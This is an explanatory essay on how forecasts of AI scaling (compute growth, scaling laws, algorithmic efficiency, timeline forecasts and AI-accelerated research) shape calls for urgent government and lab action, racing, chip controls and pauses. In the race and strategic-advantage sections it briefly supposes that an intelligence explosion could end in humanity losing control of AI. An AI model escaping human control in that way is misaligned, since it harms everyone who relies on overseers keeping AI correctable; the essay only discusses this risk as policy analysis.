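# How expected progress from AI scaling affects when governments and labs act

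## From a scaling forecast to a call for action

For more than a decade, companies have improved artificial intelligence (AI) models largely by building bigger ones and giving them more computing power and data. Most experts expect the improvement to continue. Many company heads, officials and researchers conclude from this that governments and companies have to act soon, whether by spending more, keeping chips from rivals, passing laws or slowing development down. Their conclusion also depends on claims about power and about how long institutions take to act, and people who share the forecast disagree sharply about those claims.

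### Compute, training and scaling

Compute means computing power and whatever supplies it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses the term for a lab's chips, data centres and electricity. A lab uses compute for serving customers, for research that makes models stronger and for research that makes them safer. These activities share the same chips, so compute used for one is unavailable for the others.

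A model gains its abilities through training. The model is a large network of simple units, joined by connections of varying strength. During training, it processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, the first and most compute-intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model also takes compute, and labs have recently got better answers by letting a model work through a problem at length before it replies.

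Scaling means improving models by training or running them with more compute and data. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on a larger dataset, but people expect scaling to work mostly because it has worked so far. Researchers found that each time they multiplied training compute by ten, performance improved by a predictable amount, and the pattern has held while model size grew about a million-fold. They call such a pattern a scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error to its size and the compute and data used to train it.

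The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", which may break down at sizes nobody has tried. They also predict technical measures, which are a poor guide to what customers will pay for. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5, for example, even though the model had improved in line with the scaling laws. Compute is also not the only source of progress. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits past gains to more efficient algorithms as well as to compute and data.

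A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Few other companies can afford to do this, because by early 2026 the compute for a single leading training run cost about $500 million.

### The argument in six steps

Advocates of urgent action seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Written down, it goes like this:

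1. Compute and data will keep growing.
2. Capability will grow with them.
3. A stated capability will therefore arrive by about a stated date.
4. Whoever is behind then suffers a large or lasting loss.
5. The remedy takes time to work.
6. So action must start now.

The predicted capability is usually some version of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead, and they differ on how capable a system must be to qualify.

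These six lines mix different kinds of claim. Past growth in compute is a measurement, since people can count chips and spending. Future growth is an extrapolation, but a fairly well-supported one, because companies have to order chips and build data centres long before they use them. The claim that capability will follow is a less certain extrapolation, because it applies a measured relation between compute and prediction error to abilities that nobody measures by prediction error. The date is subject to both of these uncertainties, and also depends on what counts as having the capability.

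In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence in the same order. Their review for the RAND Corporation, which language models drafted and the researchers checked, rates the robustness of compute trends as high, of continued scaling laws as medium and of specific dates as low. The grades reflect how consistent and independent a signal is, so a forecast based on a highly graded signal can still be inaccurate. The review also gives a high grade to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, so a reader can reasonably take that shift more seriously than any particular year.

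The claim about loss holds that more capable AI turns into economic and military strength fast enough that a laggard cannot recover. In the strongest version, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. Scaling curves do not test this claim directly. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who controls it, and that some other actor is racing or will. A scaling forecast supports the first assumption but has little bearing on the other three.

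Remedies take time to put in place, though how much depends on the remedy. A chip plant typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Sarma and colleagues note that stronger unemployment insurance and retraining schemes need years of legislative and administrative work before they can help anyone. By contrast, a company can hold back one of its own models in days.

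The call to start now compares the time until a capability arrives with the time a remedy needs to take effect. If these are *A* and *D* years, work has to begin within *A* − *D* years. When the remedy needs four years, work can wait six years if the capability is ten years away, but should have begun two years ago if it is two years away. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the arrival date, which is the part of the forecast with the weakest support. The subtraction also gives only the latest useful starting date. If that date is still ahead, the case for starting now also has to assume that a remedy designed today is better than one designed later, with more knowledge.

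Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes most of this argument in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that if the scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay is urgent because Congress can take several years to act, so AI could reach that level first.

A scaling law relates error to compute and contains no dates, so Amodei's "year or two" must also rest on an assumption about how fast compute will grow and how much of it is enough. Amodei also describes the laws as predicting general cognitive capability, which is much broader than the technical measures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This description assumes that capability follows compute, whereas the decade of evidence behind scaling laws supports the narrower relation between compute and error. Amodei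 may still be right about the date. Sarma and colleagues caution that, in the industry generally, the firms with the largest investments often make the most aggressive claims about dates, so their spending and their forecasts are not independent evidence.

### One forecast, four kinds of advice

Suppose compute and data keep growing, capability improves as a result, and transformative AI arrives around 2030. What should a government do about it?

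A government that expects scaling to keep improving AI might try to build it faster. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump expressing a similar view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On this view, almost anything that slows the domestic industry harms national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this view, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight.

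A government might deny chips to rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum derive this from the same racing logic, under which a country should avoid slowing itself and try to slow its competitors. The United States has pursued both aims for a decade, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), speeding up innovation at home while restricting China's access to the infrastructure for frontier AI. But a government could also want chip controls so that it can be more cautious itself. In Gan's model, holding back a rival's research gives the leader more room to go slowly.

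A government that expects rapid progress from scaling might regulate at once. In one essay, Amodei calls for mandatory testing of powerful models, similar to aviation safety testing, because he thinks the dangers will otherwise arrive before a slow legislature can respond. The essay also calls for tighter chip controls against adversaries, so the same forecast supports two of the four kinds of advice.

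A government that expects AGI soon might instead slow down. Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI may be near and may soon lead to something far more intelligent than people. They conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race, because a race could end in defeat, war or humanity losing control of AI. Gan works out the terms on which two rival powers might pause together.

How can one forecast lead to all four? Much of the answer lies in the word "behind". People who want to build faster, or to deny chips, fear that their country will fall behind another country. People who want regulation fear that the law will fall behind the technology, and people who want to slow down fear that knowledge of how to control AI will fall behind its capability. A nearer date makes every one of these gaps look worse. The remedies, however, pull against each other, since a month gained on a rival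 can be a month lost to safety research. (Supporters of speed have a reply, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out before arguing against racing: safety researchers need powerful models to study, so a slowdown would slow them as well.)

Sarma and colleagues make the general point that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may reach different conclusions because they differ in their values, their options and the risks they will tolerate. An earlier predicted date is therefore a reason to act sooner, but favouring one of the four policies also requires an argument about which gap matters most and which remedy would close it in time.

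### Leads, catch-up time, spillover and adoption

Arguments about being behind often confuse two quantities that can differ by a factor of two or more. The lead is how many months ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped.

The two would be equal if the follower made all its progress alone and at a steady pace. In practice, some of its progress is spillover from the leader through publication, copying, theft or distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it can take little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases that used as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. Spillover in general has the same limit, so the follower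 has very little left to take once the gap has nearly closed.

Gan calculates this as follows. Let *G* be the capability gap when the leader stops, *a* the follower's own progress per month, and *δ* the share of the remaining gap that spillover closes each month.

- Before the stop, a follower that keeps pace with the leader moves at *a* + *δG* per month, so the lead is *G* / (*a* + *δG*) months.
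- After the stop, spillover shrinks along with the gap, and catching up takes ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

If the leader is six months ahead and spillover supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, *δG*/*a* is about 4 and catch-up time is about twelve months. Without spillover, catching up would take six months. On these numbers, someone who assumes that a six-month lead gives six months of room to stop would understate the room by half.

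The six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time are uncertain estimates from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan infers the share of spillover from them. If the lead were four months and catch-up time still twelve, spillover would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress. With an eight-month lead, it would have to supply 58%. The size of the effect also depends on the follower. In Gan's fuller model, where compute keeps growing and stronger models speed up research, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. The length of a lead in months is therefore not enough to work out how long the leader could pause without being caught.

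Spillover is also easy to confuse with adoption, the spread of AI through an economy or a military, because writers call both "diffusion". Gan uses the word for knowledge that reaches the follower, while Sarma and colleagues use it for the technology's spread through the economy. The difference matters for the supposed loss from being behind because spillover reduces the leader's advantage, while adoption determines how much anyone benefits from the AI they have. A country that has the best model but whose firms and armed forces are slow to adopt it could gain less than a country that quickly adopts a slightly weaker one.

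Adoption has its own timeline, which varies widely by field. AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that hospital AI systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need three to five more years before widespread use. Sarma and colleagues note that American manufacturing took two to four decades to achieve the full productivity gains from electricity, but they doubt that AI will take as long, since software can reach users almost instantly.

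A forecast of AI progress may refer to when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when ordinary products use it, or when it measurably changes the economy or international power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct. A forecast based on compute estimates when the first working system will exist. Some dangers, such as a model that can help design a pathogen, begin on that date. An economic or military loss that depends on adoption may come years later, which leaves more time for a remedy than the forecast suggests.

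## How growth in compute is turned into a date

To predict when scaling will produce a given capability, a forecaster needs to know how much compute developers use now, how fast that amount is growing and how much the capability will require. Forecasters can estimate the first two reasonably well from chip sales, electricity use and company accounts. They have to infer the third, because nobody can measure it until someone has built the capability, and much of their disagreement comes from these inferences.

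### What a scaling law predicts

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and measured each model's loss. Loss is a measure of prediction error, and it falls as the model gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. As long as the model and its dataset were large enough, loss fell as a power of compute:

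*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^*α*, with *α* ≈ 0.05

Here *C* is training compute and *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. Ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so each tenfold increase removes about 11% of the remaining loss. Under this formula, loss keeps falling as compute grows, but each further 11% reduction requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

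Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which separates the model from its data:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

*N* is the number of adjustable connections in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are fitted constants, with *α* about 0.34 and *β* about 0.28. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade off model size against the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in about equal proportion. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how this result strengthened a belief that anyone who allocated a large compute budget well could improve performance fairly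 predictably.

Neither formula predicts what a model with a given loss can do. Some researchers reported "emergent abilities", which large models had, small ones lacked, and extrapolation from the small ones did not reveal. Gupta and Reddie think these reports encouraged officials to imagine a compute threshold that someone might cross first. Critics replied that treating training compute as a measure of reasoning was a category error. Training compute is also a poor measure of military usefulness. Gupta and Reddie describe Ukrainian forces using models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times weaker than a leading AI chip.

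### From a growth rate to a date

Let *K*₀ be the compute of today's largest training runs. If it grows at a constant rate *g*, then after *t* years it is

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀·e^(*gt*)

and reaching *M* times today's level takes ln(*M*) / *g* years. The same sum is easier in doublings. Suppose a capability needs 100 times today's compute, which is 6.6 doublings. If compute doubles every six months, the capability arrives in 3.3 years. If it doubles every year, the capability arrives in 6.6 years.

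If the forecaster has the requirement wrong by a factor of ten, the error amounts to only 3.3 doublings, which moves the date by 1.7 years at the faster pace and 3.3 years at the slower one. The method's main attraction is that, while growth is fast and steady, a forecaster can be very unsure of the requirement and still give a fairly narrow range of dates.

The growth rates themselves come mostly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives these figures:

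| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | about 6.6 months |

At the first of these rates, 100 times today's compute is 2.9 years away. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for that rate is 4× to 6× a year, which would put that level 2.6 to 3.3 years away. In the table, spending rises 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, so total compute grows roughly fivefold. Most of the growth therefore depends on companies continuing to spend more, and a smaller part on better chips.

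Developers also learn to get more from the same compute. Forecasters account for this with "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a hundredfold increase takes 1.7 years.

Nobody knows the efficiency figure well. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three similar estimates, but they agree less than they seem to because they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's figure, equivalent to a halving every eight months, is for the compute needed to train models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate 3× a year in *The Price of Progress*, based on the price of running models on benchmarks. The third estimate is Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic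 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a much higher number by tracking how much compute developers need to train a model to a level that others have already reached, and by averaging across levels with subjective weights.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. If physical compute also grows 5× a year, a hundredfold rise in effective compute takes two years at the low end of that interval and ten months at the high end. A millionfold rise takes six years at the low end and two and a half at the high end.

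Ho also explains that multiplying the two rates may be a mistake because some improvements help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. Some of the apparently steady gains in efficiency may come from a few old inventions that help more as training runs get larger. In that case, efficiency gains would slow when growth in compute did. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and frontier models use hundreds of millions of times more. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the rest of the efficiency gains.

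The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, provides another check on the link between compute and capability. Its best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One would expect a straight line if each multiplication of compute added a fixed number of points. But non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year, so a forecaster who knew exactly how training compute would grow, but extrapolated from the older kind of model, would have expected less than half of the progress that followed. Ho also notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

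More careful forecasts use a probability distribution for each number. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older example, lets the user set ranges for investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement, and returns a probability for each year. It uses scaling laws to bound the compute requirement. Using distributions makes the uncertainty visible, but the result still depends on the assumption that a low enough prediction error is sufficient for transformative AI.

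### What could slow the growth

Training compute has been growing faster than the world's supply of chips, but it can't do so indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as total supply. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch concludes that this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

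Money is probably not the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders accepted the risk largely because Google and Broadcom, which profit from the equipment, agreed to cover part of any loss. But the large cloud companies have less room than before to pay from their own earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five of them was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth at the same pace depends increasingly on borrowing, and therefore on lenders' confidence in future revenue.

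Construction takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the delay between planning a project and using it at about half a year for buying chips, one to two years for a data centre, two to three for a very large one with its own power plant, and four to five for a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the delay. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer delays slow the whole sequence. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would come in about 2035, rather than in 2030 as a simple extrapolation suggests.

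That estimate assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but expansion has since been faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put the growth of compute spending at 3× a year for OpenAI and 4× for Anthropic. Developers have also learned to build at several sites at once, and a gigawatt data centre now takes about 2.1 years to build. Those who argued that bigger projects take longer still think so, but they allow that the effect may be smaller.

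Power and chip supply limit how far training compute can grow. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030, with power likely to run short first and chip manufacturing second. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. Growth of 5× a year would close that 400-fold gap in 3.7 years, so the trend could continue until about 2029 before reaching the size that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. According to Epoch AI, memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor limited chip supply in 2025, rather than the processors themselves.

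Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI expects them to reach a useful maximum of about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer generally does better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer but the number and quality of chips in each run kept growing as before, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×.

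Developers may also run out of text. The Longterm Wiki reports an Epoch AI estimate of around 300 trillion tokens of good public text, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. They can replace some of it with model-written text, or by having models practice on problems that a computer can mark. Forecasters disagree about how much text these methods can replace, and the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 don't help answer this because they describe training on human text.

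Together, these limits suggest that growth will slow around the end of the decade, though the date is uncertain. New chip capacity is already growing more slowly than in 2023, when it rose about sixfold. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects compute, investment, data, hardware and energy to keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists four most credible reasons why growth might leave this trend: a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, supply bottlenecks, and the automation of research, which would speed growth up.

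### Why a slowdown concentrates the chance in the near term

An expected slowdown in compute growth delays the capabilities that need the most compute, but not those that arrive before it begins. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for three years and then only doubles each year. A capability that needs 10,000 times today's compute would arrive in 9.3 years, instead of 5.7 without the slowdown. One that needs 100 times today's compute would still arrive in 2.9 years, just before growth slows.

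A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute is needed has to spread probability over many possible amounts. The simplest way is to give each doubling of compute the same chance of being enough, say 5%, given that no earlier doubling was. With two doublings a year, the chance of reaching the required amount within a year is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%. With one doubling every two years, it is 1 − 0.95^½, or 2.5%.

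The capability has a 34% chance of arriving in the four fast years, when compute doubles eight times. The ten slow years that follow, with five doublings, add 15 percentage points. Arrival is more likely in the first period because it contains more doublings, not because the forecaster has any special reason to think that the capability is close.

Someone who gives the capability a 34% chance of arriving by 2030 should expect a long wait if it hasn't arrived by then. A government with this forecast might therefore treat the late 2020s as unusually dangerous while still thinking that the capability will probably not arrive in those years.

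The 5% is assumed for ease of calculation. Someone who thinks today's methods lack an essential ingredient would assign much less than 5% to each of the next few doublings, and fast growth would then only mean that developers reach those doublings sooner. The calculation also counts only physical compute. If efficiency keeps improving after growth in chip supply slows, growth in effective compute slows less, and the probability is less concentrated in the early years. If efficiency depends on scale, as the transformer experiments suggest, the probability is more concentrated in those years.

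### When AI does the research

So far *g* has been a constant set by budgets, factories and human researchers. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, would make *g* depend on how capable AI already is. Growth could then speed up even if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

Whether progress would keep speeding up depends on the returns to research. The usual model measures these by how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Each round of improvement makes the next one quicker if that number is above one, and the process fades out if it is below one. Ho reports that published estimates fall on both sides of one. Many of them assume that efficiency grows only 3× a year. If that is too low, they understate the chance of a runaway process. They also leave out the possibility that efficiency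 gains need larger training runs, in which case they overstate that chance.

By November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and assesses their risks, had spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data, staffing data and about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.

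If that pace held steady, it would halve the waiting time in a forecast based on the old pace, from 3.3 years to about 1.7. The evidence for it is less solid than the headline figure suggests. Depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, the speed-up is anywhere from 1.1× to 2.9×, and it falls to 1.4× when the comparison includes models from other labs. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

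The choice of which speed to measure also matters. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone plausibly speed up individual Anthropic researchers by a factor of more than two. The two figures can both be correct because the amount of code merged is a different measure from researchers' progress.

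A twofold speed-up is also far from full automation. Epoch AI asked in October whether AI could yet automate AI research and answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Even full automation might not produce an immediate explosion. In a July report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell points out that millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Some research has to happen in order, and extra workers don't shorten it.

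This makes the compute curve less informative for forecasters. A rapid feedback loop could bring a capability forward by years with no visible change in chip sales, and a forecast that includes such a loop depends on a parameter that nobody has measured well.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts of compute are the easiest to check. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, published in March 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre expected frontier models to use about 1,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s, or about a million times as much when algorithmic progress is included. He started from compute doubling every seven months. Costs were doubling every ten months, and he made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that cost growth would slow as costs approached what private companies could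 afford.

The physical half of the projection looks accurate so far. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about the limits to scaling, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Grok 4 took 25 times as many and appeared 28 months later, which means a doubling about every six months. Another factor of 40 would complete the thousandfold increase, and at the pace Scharre projected, that takes until the second half of 2028. Labs keep the size of most recent training runs secret, so the true frontier may be further along. The algorithmic half is much harder to check, since it depends on the efficiency estimates that range from 2× to 50× a year. Even if Scharre's forecast of compute is correct, that is little evidence that anyone can forecast what the compute will make possible.

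The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a rapid passage from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its measurable predictions for 2025 with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a respectable result for a detailed scenario written in advance, and later raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in. At 65% of the predicted pace, the passage to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if growth in compute and staff slowed as they expected.

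Since then the group's dates have moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main evidence was METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before AI systems fail at it too often. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four.

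Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was so impressive. Going from three years to one saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new pace. Roughly a third of the revision, then, may have come from a change of opinion about the requirement, and the rest from new measurements. (This is only a rough division, since the group's model does not treat the trend as a simple exponential.)

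By August the group itself was calling the method's weaknesses "huge" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They write that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a forecast based on revenue and one they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. An engineer who gets no help has a speed-up of one, so they subtract one, estimate how fast the remainder doubles and extend the trend to the level that an automated coder would give. The new methods moved the group's dates slightly earlier and made the group somewhat more confident.

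METR's study changed the forecast again within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI assistance on that scale put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather have it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

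The group is more willing than most forecasters to publish its errors and change course. Its November revision also shows how much a date can depend on one piece of evidence. The revision rests on a single study of one company, and METR itself says the study's central estimate of 2× could easily be 1.3× or 3×. The group wrote quickly because of the urgency and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to affect the main conclusion.

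Other well-informed people's forecasts still differed widely that month. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had until recently thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its sudden success in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

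Some of this difference comes from definitions, since a minimal AGI is a much lower bar than full automation. In a large survey of AI researchers cited in the April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so agreeing on definitions would not end the disagreement.

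A more basic criticism of AGI forecasts is that nobody can yet tell which forecasters to trust. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can look back over hundreds of such days and count how often it rained. AGI forecasters can't do this because AGI has not happened yet. Benchmarks might serve as intermediate tests, but models often reach the ceiling on leading ones within two years, and some models have seen the questions in training. Independent researchers have seldom tested the influential compute-based forecasting models the way climate or economic models are tested. Outsiders also can't see in real time what the labs' best systems can do. Forecasts can even change the date they predict, because an early date may attract the investment that buys the compute.

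Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments use forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios, preparing for several plausible futures without waiting to agree on how likely each one is. They also suggest deciding in advance which observations would force a change of plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects unaided, or AI largely automating more than half of AI research. They want forecasters to say how a date would change under different policies, because officials can learn little from a probability alone about whether a particular action would help.

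## What falling behind is expected to cost

An early date for transformative AI should worry a government only if arriving second costs it something. People who call for urgent action have at least five costs in mind:

- One country gains a decisive strategic advantage and can dominate the rest.
- The leader's advantage compounds, because better models do better AI research.
- A rival gets a dangerous cyber or military capability first.
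- A country comes to depend on a rival's technology, markets and rules.
- The race is so close that nobody makes time for safety work.

The arrival date matters a great deal for some of these and hardly at all for others.

### A decisive strategic advantage

Philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining it as a technological or other advantage large enough to allow "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that, in a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". A country could also lose almost everything without anyone ruling the world. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if its Communist Party falls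 from power or the country stops being a great power.

How much a country loses by falling behind depends less on when superintelligence is built than on how fast military power shifts afterwards. As Katzke and Futerman explain in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage only if its military power pulls far ahead very quickly. If AI spread gradually through the economy, as new technologies did in the Industrial Revolution, the leading country might gain no such advantage.

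A country may also need a large lead to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine that a country with AI at level 30 could dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leader would then have to get far ahead before its rival stole its models or sabotaged its data centres. They rate AI companies' security at about two or three on a five-level scale, well short of what would stop a determined and well-resourced state. An intelligence explosion might still create a large gap, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

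Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that anyone could dominate another major power. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. To change this, AI would have to allow either a first strike that completely disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

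Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions one way this might happen, in which robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The interceptors would help against missiles but not against smuggled bombs. Rendall and colleagues make the more general objection that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Fearon's chapter already answers this by arguing that if superintelligence can do anything physics allows, no policy offers protection from it. Racing to build it would make little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

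Supporters of racing have also left much of their plan blank. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists questions they would need to answer, including which weapons would be decisive, how intelligent the AI would have to be, and whether persuasion and propaganda could achieve the same result without violence. In a forum post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz adds that being much stronger has often not been enough. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted. (A winner who cared less about killing civilians might have fewer difficulties, so these cases are only partly reassuring.)

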